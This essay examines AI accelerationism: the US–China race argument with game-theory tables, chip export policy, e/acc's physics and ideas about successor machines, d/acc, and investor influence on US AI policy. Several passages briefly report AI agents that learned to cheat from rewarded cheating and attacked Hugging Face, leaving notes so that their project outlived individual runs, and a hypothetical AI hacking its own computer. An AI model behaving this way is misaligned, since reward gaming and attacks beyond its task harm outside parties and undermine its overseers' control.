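Andreessen also suggested that people might take the barriers as good news, because they mean AI will not "destroy all the jobs or kill everybody". Rules about hospitals may well slow the loss of hospital jobs, but they don't protect anyone from an AI agent that breaks into computers or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

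## The claim that slowing AI hands power to China

Near the end of his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argues that delaying AI would benefit China. He writes that China sees AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control, full stop". He expects China to spread its version through the 5G networks it powers, the countries it lends to and consumer apps such as TikTok. He proposes the strategy Ronald Reagan used against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose". He wants Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance", including inside China.

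David Sacks made a similar case from the White House. When the administration launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable", according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*. At Davos in January 2026, he described the doomer mindset as a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 state laws could make America lose the race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Donald Trump has gone further and claimed that China promotes the fear.

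The argument needs four premises:

- China will not slow down of its own accord.
- A country that gets ahead stays ahead.
- The leader sets the terms for everyone else.
- If the United States holds back, China will not hold back in return.

The race argument also assumes that the winner controls its AI. A country that loses control of its AI has not won anything, so the argument does not address the fear of losing control.

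### The race as a game

Two hypothetical countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since 10 beats 6 and 4 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 4, although both would have preferred 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

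The example can also include a catastrophe that would bring each country a loss of 100, whoever caused it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% when one country races and 10% when both do, each country's expected loss from it is 5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| A country's choice | Rival holds back, no catastrophe possible | Rival races, no catastrophe possible | Rival holds back, catastrophe possible | Rival races, catastrophe possible |
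|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Race | 10 | 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

Slowing down now gives a country a better outcome whatever its rival does, so a country that believes these numbers should slow down even if it is sure its rival won't.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A country gains 4 points by racing and, at a 5% risk, loses 5. If each racer added only 3 percentage points of risk, racing would again be the better choice for each country, and both would end up with 4 − 6 = −2 when they could have had 6. The race would then be bad for both countries, but the danger would be too small to make either stop alone, so they would need an agreement.

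The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. Andreessen would surely put life under Chinese dominance well below 0. If it is −20 and the risk is again 5%, a country whose rival races gets −25 by holding back and −6 by racing, so it should race. If the rival holds back, the country still does better by holding back, which gets it 6, than by racing, which gets it 5. Each country then does best by matching the other, and the outcome depends mostly on whether each can check what the other is doing.

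An accelerationist could object that a payoff of 4 for racing together is too low, because a race brings new medicines sooner. The game also leaves out the many companies involved, intermediate speeds, and what a leader might do with its lead, such as using some of it to work on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model, in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that adding teams, increasing the enmity between them, and letting them know more about one another's progress can each raise the danger, so openness alone may not calm a race.

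Andreessen considers only the left half of the table because he thinks an AI that turns on people is impossible, but the right half also matters to anyone who doubts that.

### How long a lead lasts

Chinese models are behind American ones, but it is hard to say how far. The research group Bloomberg Intelligence put the average performance gap at 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, and at 6% that month, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

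These figures can all be right, because models that score almost the same on a test may differ a lot on harder work. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month gap means a nearly sixfold difference in time horizon.

The gap in scores narrowed while the federal government was removing restrictions on AI, so letting companies go as fast as they like has not been enough to keep a lead. Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies copy American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. To the extent that Chinese companies copy, a slower American frontier would slow them too, even without any agreement, but it wouldn't stop them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder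 to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies, and some of those Chinese companies would keep finding their own improvements.

Andreessen and Horowitz have themselves given reasons to doubt that an American lead in AI can last. Andreessen calls AI "the easiest material in the world to come by" and says it will be everywhere, like air. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download. The summary of a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a talk on open models, says that American laboratories employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". If all this is true, the United States can stay ahead only by inventing things faster than others copy them, and its lead at any moment will be short.

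With a nine-month lead, American companies could spend some time on safety without falling behind. A lead of a few weeks would be too short for that, but it would also do little to justify the risks of a race.

### Whether the leader sets the terms

American businesses are already adopting Chinese models, even though China is behind in AI. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees say that startups and large companies use downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. a16z claims that the Chinese model DeepSeek runs inside "every major US company and university lab", which is surely an exaggeration.

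Horowitz's firm fears that such models will spread Beijing's values around the world, for instance when they describe the Tiananmen Square massacre. That worry is reasonable, but American companies lost these customers because their models cost more and were less open, even though they were more capable. They could offer cheap open models without training anything more powerful than they already have. The House chairs also recommend American open models, and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

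Being first matters much more in hacking. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected organizations time to fix their software. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, its government might have been the only one to know about the flaws. Dwarkesh Patel made this argument to Jensen Huang on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, and it is the best support for the premise that the leader sets the terms. The argument supports building such a model first and then handling it carefully, but Andreessen also wants companies to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

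### Whether China would hold back

Andreessen's account of Chinese policy is partly right. Chinese police use AI for surveillance on an enormous scale, and since 2023 the government has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But the government also wants growth, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. It is therefore unlikely to slow down voluntarily.

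China does restrict its own companies, however. Under its 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. California's SB 53 requires no approval before release. Most of the Chinese rules serve political control rather than safety, but they still burden companies, and Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while complying with them. That makes it harder to believe Sacks's warning that state laws could make the United States lose the AI race to China.

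China's government also acknowledges the larger dangers. In November 2023 it joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. An official Chinese AI safety framework, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk. Such statements are easy to make, however, and neither document commits China to slowing AI development.

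In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These controls show that Beijing will limit its companies' business for the sake of security. But they restrict who gets the technology, so a Chinese laboratory can comply without slowing work on its models.

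The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI, with modest results. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Huang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that dialogue between American and Chinese researchers was "glaringly missing" and that the two sides should try to agree on what not to use AI for.

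The Cold War offers evidence for both sides. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly built a vast program to make them. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the cheating. Reagan, whose slogan Andreessen borrows, wanted to win the Cold War but still thought a verified limit was worth having. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

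Limits on AI would probably be easier to verify than limits on germ weapons but harder to verify than limits on missiles. Training the largest models takes huge data centers that inspectors could find and count. But anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model requires. China probably wouldn't slow down merely because the United States did, but Andreessen's essay doesn't discuss whether China would accept limits that both sides could verify.

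### Selling chips to the rival

Sacks and Huang both argued for selling China the chips it needs to catch up in AI, which is odd if Chinese dominance is the greatest danger. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed to satisfy those rules. Sacks said that the best chips should not go to China, but called the H20 "deprecated" (Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025)). He also argued that the sales would keep the Chinese company Huawei from gaining more of the world market (Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025)).

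Huang wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He said that October that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune (2025)). He also had a lot of revenue at stake. He told Patel that China already has plenty of chips, and that its abundant energy lets it make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

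Patel replied that Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much as the United States, so any extra chips would help it train better models and run more copies of them. He also doubted that sales create lasting dependence, since China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built strong competitors to both. When he asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips if they could make their own, Huang said, "Because our chips are better." That answer undercuts Huang's claim that withholding the chips would make little difference.

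In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed the claim that Huawei's best chip was a real competitor. The rule that followed in January required that the chips be independently tested in the United States and that Chinese buyers check their own customers. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). On the day Sacks spoke of pessimism at Davos, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licenses for such exports, despite opposition in the White House (Roll Call (2026)).

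Far fewer chips reached China than the government approved. The committee released the licensing figures in November 2026. Most of the other information comes from two Reuters stories carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Stage | Advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
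| The US government licensed, same period | 879,000 |
| Delivered by May 2026 | None, according to Reuters |
| Delivered by July 2026 | "Very few", according to a Commerce Department official |
| Delivered by November 2026 | About 10,000 H200s each to several large internet companies |
| Held in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, accounted for about 31% of the licensed chips. The figure for Hong Kong is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that covered all 600,000 chips, the price would be only $4,000 a chip, and an H200 sells for many times that. Some of the chips may have been sold in another quarter or not yet sold.

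Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 deliveries. Within days of Trump's decision, Sacks said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" because they wanted independence in semiconductors (Advisor Perspectives (2025)). He explained that the plan had been to take market share from Huawei with "lagging" chips, but the Chinese government had "figured that out". His account implies that the strategy depended on China not noticing its purpose. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when Beijing let in the first H200s in August 2026, it required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

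Chinese companies also found other ways to use American chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks this may have happened in data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Two days before the rule took effect, and the week after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

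Huang's position is at least coherent. He told Patel that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was "lunacy", and he treats AI as an industry in which the United States should win customers everywhere, including China. But if AI is that kind of industry, coming second would be a commercial setback, and avoiding it would not justify grave risks. Sacks called the consequences of losing "unthinkable" but still defended chip sales to China. He could reply that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips, and that weakening Huawei justified the sales. That might have been a fair trade if China had accepted it, but the United States would still have been giving its rival more computing power.

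Export controls are also a way to protect America's lead without giving up safety rules at home. After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. Both favor tighter controls, so they have an interest in saying this, and the controls may also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. But withholding chips slows China directly, while dropping safety tests saves an American laboratory a few weeks at best and adds to a danger that both countries share.

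## Effective accelerationism and the case for accepting the risk

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks want faster AI because they think it will benefit people, or at least Americans. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) instead argued from physics that the universe favors the growth of intelligence, biological or not, and that people should speed this growth up. If they are right, even replacing humans with machines could count as progress.

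### From Nick Land to e/acc

Much of effective accelerationism's vocabulary comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land was the dominant influence in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick University, which had no official status, according to Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*. He treated capitalism and technology as a single self-reinforcing process that uses people only while they are necessary. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994), a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth, and "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

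Land offers no program for bringing this about. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he likens the situation to a "brake failure", in which events move faster than societies can decide how to respond. The philosopher Vincent Lê argues in *The no-human future* (2026) that Land's vision is much darker than the version technology executives have taken from it.

E/acc grew out of audio conversations on Twitter, often at three or four in the morning, among Guillaume Verdon (as Beff Jezos), a user called bayeslord and a few others. They recalled its origins in a later conversation, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon said they bonded over mocking effective altruists and chose the name partly to "troll" them. Bayeslord said that Nick Bostrom's paper on global surveillance as a defense against catastrophic inventions and Sam Bankman-Fried's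 growing political influence had unsettled him. He added that the group had been too busy to write long essays, and that publishing only short principles turned out to give critics less to attack.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a tweet in May 2022. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the main statement of its doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on July 10. Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon in December 2023.

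Andreessen joined the recorded conversation in early 2023, months before his essays. He wasn't sure he was a "full effective accelerationist", but called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". His reasons were economic. He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s, and that it keeps people from living better and turns politics into a fight over who gets what. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it", though Andreessen had left out the physics. In his manifesto that October, Andreessen credited Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and named Land and bayeslord among his patron saints.

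### The argument from physics

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who proposed a theory called dissipative adaptation while at MIT. He studied collections of particles that receive a continuing supply of energy from an outside source, such as light or vibration. The particles can use some of this energy to move into a new arrangement and then release it as heat. Once the heat has spread into the surroundings, the particles are unlikely to reabsorb it and reverse the move, so over time they may drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that source. England suggested that this might help explain how life began.

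*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* builds on this theory in five steps:

1. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, energy spread too thinly to use).
2. Life replicates because more living things capture more free energy.
3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so the universe favors intelligence too.
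4. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms under the same pressure, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The trouble starts with the first step. England's work builds on a well-established result about how often a change happens compared with its exact reverse. In a simple case,

rate of change / rate of its reverse = e^σ

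where σ is the entropy that the change produces, in suitable units. This doesn't tell us which of two different changes will happen more often. Suppose some particles can move into arrangement B, which produces 10 units of entropy, or arrangement C, which produces 5. B could be much harder to reach, as in this invented example:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy produced (σ) | 10 | 5 |
| How many times faster than the reverse (e^σ) | 22,026 | 148 |
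| Rate of the reverse change, per second | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 |
| Rate of the change itself, per second | 0.000022 | 0.0148 |

The particles move into C about 670 times as often, although C produces half as much entropy. Similarly, a library would produce a great deal of entropy by burning, but it can stand for centuries because nothing sets it alight. England's equations include a term for how easily particles can reach each arrangement, but the e/acc version leaves it out. In a 2021 experiment, England and his colleagues found that a group of small flapping robots tended to settle into patterns in which their motion jostled them least. Matter under a steady supply of energy can organize itself, but it doesn't always do so in ways that absorb more energy.

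The later steps depend on analogy. Nobody has derived the behavior of markets from England's equations, and producing entropy doesn't require intelligence. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. A defender could answer that, per kilogram, a human body gives off thousands of times more than the Sun. But a forest fire also gives off far more power per kilogram than the living forest, even though the fire burns itself out.

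### From "is" to "should"

Even if the universe did favor bigger and smarter civilizations, it wouldn't follow that people should help. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The e/acc notes make this move by changing a word. They first describe matter turning free energy into "entropy", but when they introduce the "will of the universe", they describe civilizations turning it into "utility". Unlike entropy, which is a physical quantity, utility means usefulness to somebody, and we can't learn from physics whose usefulness matters.

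A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about this, but the patient still has good reason to want treatment.

Verdon gave a fuller defense in 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him at a conference in Berkeley for the podcast Manifold. Verdon said that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a living thing is likely to survive. He would rather measure survival itself by the free energy a civilization captures, which he considers objective. He prefers the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they can use.

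Pain evolved as a warning, which explains why people feel it but does not show that only survival should matter. People want even a harmless toothache to stop. A measurement can also be objective without being a good goal. Body weight is objective, for example, but weighing more does not mean that a person is living better.

Verdon also says that progress is "inevitable", which makes it puzzling that he campaigns for it. His best answer is the slogan "accelerate or die", by which he means that people who embrace technology will shape the future and those who don't will fade out. This advice is for people who already want their families and ideas to last, so it avoids Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". But these people also have a strong reason to avoid extinction, so the slogan gives them no reason to accelerate if doing so carries a serious risk of extinction.

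### Variance and ruin

Verdon argues for accepting the risk on the grounds that progress needs variance. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness. He applies the theorem to companies, cultures and policies, and argues that regulators slow everyone's adaptation by reducing variety.

Hsu suggested that worried people would accept as much variance as possible, as long as someone reduced the risk of a terrible outcome for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the most important inventions are also rare and unpredictable. Some precautions do prevent good surprises along with bad ones, but others mostly limit losses. Fire codes haven't stopped architects from experimenting, and virologists can make discoveries in sealed laboratories.

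Fisher's theorem also assumes that something survives to be selected. If 900 of 1,000 startups fail, the other 100 carry on and people copy what worked, but there is only one humanity. Verdon compares caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing. But a sensible investor avoids bets that could lose everything. With a 1% chance of total ruin each year, the chance of lasting a century is 37%, and high returns in the good years don't improve those odds.

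He is right that technological stagnation has its dangers. His example is an asteroid that wipes out a civilization without the technology to deflect it. But impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen only about once in 100 million years, so a 50-year delay would add a risk of roughly one in two million.

Verdon also argues that worrying about a disaster can bring it about. He calls this "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for a belief that makes itself come true. He is partly right, since fear of AI helped inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which then made AI more capable. His advice to stop thinking about doom is less convincing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had learned to cheat because OpenAI's training rewarded cheating, and optimism would not have changed that.

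### What e/acc writers say about human survival

In their 2022 notes, Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun circles the Earth. Verdon described himself as a post-humanist and wrote that consciousness must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars.

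*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical commentary, rejects some critics' claim that Verdon does not care whether anything conscious survives. Verdon and bayeslord do value consciousness, but they say there is no need to worry about intelligent machines without it, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic advantage. Nothing in thermodynamics is known to imply this. If they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could end with a galaxy full of machinery and no conscious beings.

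Other technologists have looked forward to machine successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

Verdon had softened his tone by 2026 but had not retracted the doctrine. He told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will "become low fitness and die out", while others may edit their genes or merge with machines. He was "at peace with all these paths". But he hoped for a "symbiotic outcome", said people need not leave their brains behind, and wanted to avoid a war between humans and machines.

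There is a large moral difference between people choosing over generations to become something else and an AI killing people who never agreed to it. Verdon hopes for the first, but he measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which is based only on how much energy a civilization captures. If machines killed everyone and went on to capture more of the Sun's energy, civilization would have risen on that scale. To call that a catastrophe, Verdon would have to value something besides captured energy.

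It is also hard to know how literally to take Verdon's early statements. He told Hsu's colleague that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character", designed to oppose the AI safety movement even though his own views were more moderate. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, notes on his debate with Connor Leahy in early 2024, likewise found him much more reasonable there than on Twitter. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he accepted that better policy and institutions were needed, but thought it was "far too early". It also says that people should slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in Minecraft hacked its own computer instead, and takes Verdon to agree. OpenAI's agents did something close to that when they attacked Hugging Face.

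### Machines that serve and machines that succeed

In Land's account, the techno-capital machine uses people, and in Verdon's it may outgrow them. Andreessen took Land's phrase but reversed its meaning, writing that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us".

Andreessen and Verdon nevertheless recommend much the same policy, which is to build quickly, spread the technology widely and keep regulators away. If people lose control of AI, Andreessen's case for speed fails by his own standards, since he wants AI to benefit people, but Verdon's could still hold if the machines kept growing. Somebody who cares about people can therefore accept the policy only if Andreessen is right that people will keep control, and Verdon's physics gives them no further reason to accept it.

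Besides his argument from physics, Verdon told Hsu that current AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", because they start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. This is close to Andreessen's denial, and the July incident partly supports it, as some agents willingly ended their own runs. But those agents also left notes for one another, which let a shared project continue after individual agents stopped.

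Energy use is one example of how far the two goals can diverge. Andreessen wants everybody to reach the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. If the starting point is American energy use per person, today's population would use nearly 80,000 terawatts. If the nuclear plants he favors produced all of it on Earth, their waste heat would equal about two-thirds of the sunlight the planet absorbs, enough to warm it by more than 30°C. He may expect much of the growth to happen on other planets, but people could not cope with that much heat on Earth, though a civilization of machines might.

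### Defensive acceleration

The main alternative among technologists comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay for bringing together ideas usually treated as opposed. According to 80,000 Hours, both Andreessen and campaigners on AI risk welcomed Buterin's essay.

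The idea behind d/acc is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Better air filtering, for example, makes engineered viruses less dangerous and is useless as a weapon. The summit that ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) also covered secure software, ways for the public to work out what is true, and decentralized AI. One startup program offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses to develop defensive technologies, in return for an option to invest $250,000.

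D/acc is harder to apply to AI itself, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Buterin accepts that defense may not be enough, and in January 2025 he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to gain time in an emergency.

Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), an episode of the a16z crypto show that Andreessen's firm rebroadcast on its main podcast in April. Buterin said he wasn't opposed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but thought it would be safer arriving in eight years than in four, according to a report on Coinlive. Elsewhere he has contrasted his approach with "undifferentiated acceleration", in a passage that erdscribe quotes.

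Despite their different labels, the two both favor open-source software and fear that a few companies or governments will control AI. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, which would let one side dominate everyone else. He describes a world government using a single AI to manufacture consent, and says he would rather die than live under it. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, like the permanent world tyranny that Peter Thiel fears, so Verdon dismisses only some of the ways such a catastrophe could happen.

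E/acc's answer to d/acc is that nobody can steer technological development. Verdon and bayeslord wrote in 2022 that society is too complex and chaotic for central planners to control, and that free markets adapt better. They are right about detailed plans, but a precaution doesn't require a detailed forecast. Towns build levees even though nobody can predict the weather a month ahead. Verdon would counter AI misuse by giving more people better AI, and he expects the United States and China to cheat on any agreement to pause.

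Speed could also widen the gap Verdon fears. At the current pace, a nine-month lead means a nearly sixfold difference in time horizon, compared with about 2.4 times at half that pace. Unless open models shorten the lead, acceleration makes each month of it more dangerous. This gives someone with Verdon's fears a reason to prefer Buterin's approach.

### The movement in 2026

Verdon told Hsu's colleague, "We won, right? At least for now," meaning that e/acc had helped keep the government from over-regulating AI. He thought this might be starting to reverse. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the movement's bet on Donald Trump backfired.

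Verdon still uses the e/acc label and applies it to Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. He calls Elon Musk's plans for satellites around the Sun "straight up e/acc gospel". The New Atlantis named Andreessen, Tan and the former US official Jim O'Neill among the people drawn to e/acc, some of whom added the label to their online names. "Accelerationist" has since become a looser term, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has called himself one while supporting limits on AI.

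Verdon once wanted no central control, but now thinks a few simple rules from the top might be acceptable, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. For now, he still prefers no regulation until people understand how the technology works. He also plans to set out the physics more carefully in peer-reviewed papers with researchers from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's group.

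## How investors and executives shaped US federal AI policy from 2025

Events since January 2025 partly support Verdon's claim that accelerationists won. Several technology investors and executives took government posts, and policy mostly moved in the direction they wanted. But Donald Trump disliked regulation and might have adopted similar policies without them. Better evidence of their influence would be an official document that assigned one of them a task, or a decision that changed soon after one of them intervened.

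### Who held which post

Trump named David Sacks his AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep private jobs. The limit was 130 days, but he did not serve them consecutively, so he could stay for more than a year, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). On March 26, 2026, he said his time was up (Reuters). He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts.

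Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June 2026 and start an outside institution for AI policy.

| Person | Background | Federal post | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 |
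| | | Co-chair of the science and technology council | Since March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner at a16z | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Former chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, later an executive at the data company Scale AI | Science and technology adviser to the president, and co-chair of the council | Since 2025 and March 2026 |
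| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner at a16z | Director of the federal personnel office | Since July 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and ten others | Mostly technology executives | Members of the council | Since March 2026 |

The council's other members include Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). University scientists are "nearly absent" (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). The council can only advise, and Trump appointed its members 14 months into his term, so it cannot have shaped what he did in 2025. Andreessen had informal access much earlier. In December 2024 he said he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with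 the transition.

### The January order and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office and signed a replacement on January 23 (GovCIO Media). Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

Trump's new order, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), made it federal policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". It also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which resembles Sacks's warning about "Orwellian" AI. The order contains no argument about existential risk. It assigned Sacks and two other officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

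Sacks therefore had a documented part in what came next, but his appointment probably had little influence on the decision to revoke Biden's order. The Republican platform had promised to revoke the order in July 2024, five months before Trump named Sacks and shortly before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. Sacks could still have pressed for this privately, since he had hosted a fundraiser for Trump that June.

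Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also closely followed the argument about regulatory capture. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and that the administration's laws would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers" on a level playing field.

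Vance or a speechwriter probably got the phrase from *The Little Tech Agenda*, which Andreessen and Horowitz had published seven months earlier. But a16z may not have contributed to the speech. Vance had worked in venture capital himself, Andreessen and Thiel had backed his fund, and he had made the same argument as a senator in July 2024.

Vance argued that AI's benefits were too large, and the motives of some companies asking for rules too suspect, to justify caution at this stage. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes him as saying that this didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". He gave no estimate of the danger, so a listener could not tell how large it would have to be to change his mind.

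### What the Action Plan recommended

Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. Constantin says Krishnan "shaped" it. Investors clearly influenced this plan, since Sacks and Krishnan both came from venture firms.

Accelerationists would welcome most of the plan's roughly 90 recommendations, including removing federal rules that hinder AI, speeding up permits for data centers, encouraging open models, and steering AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

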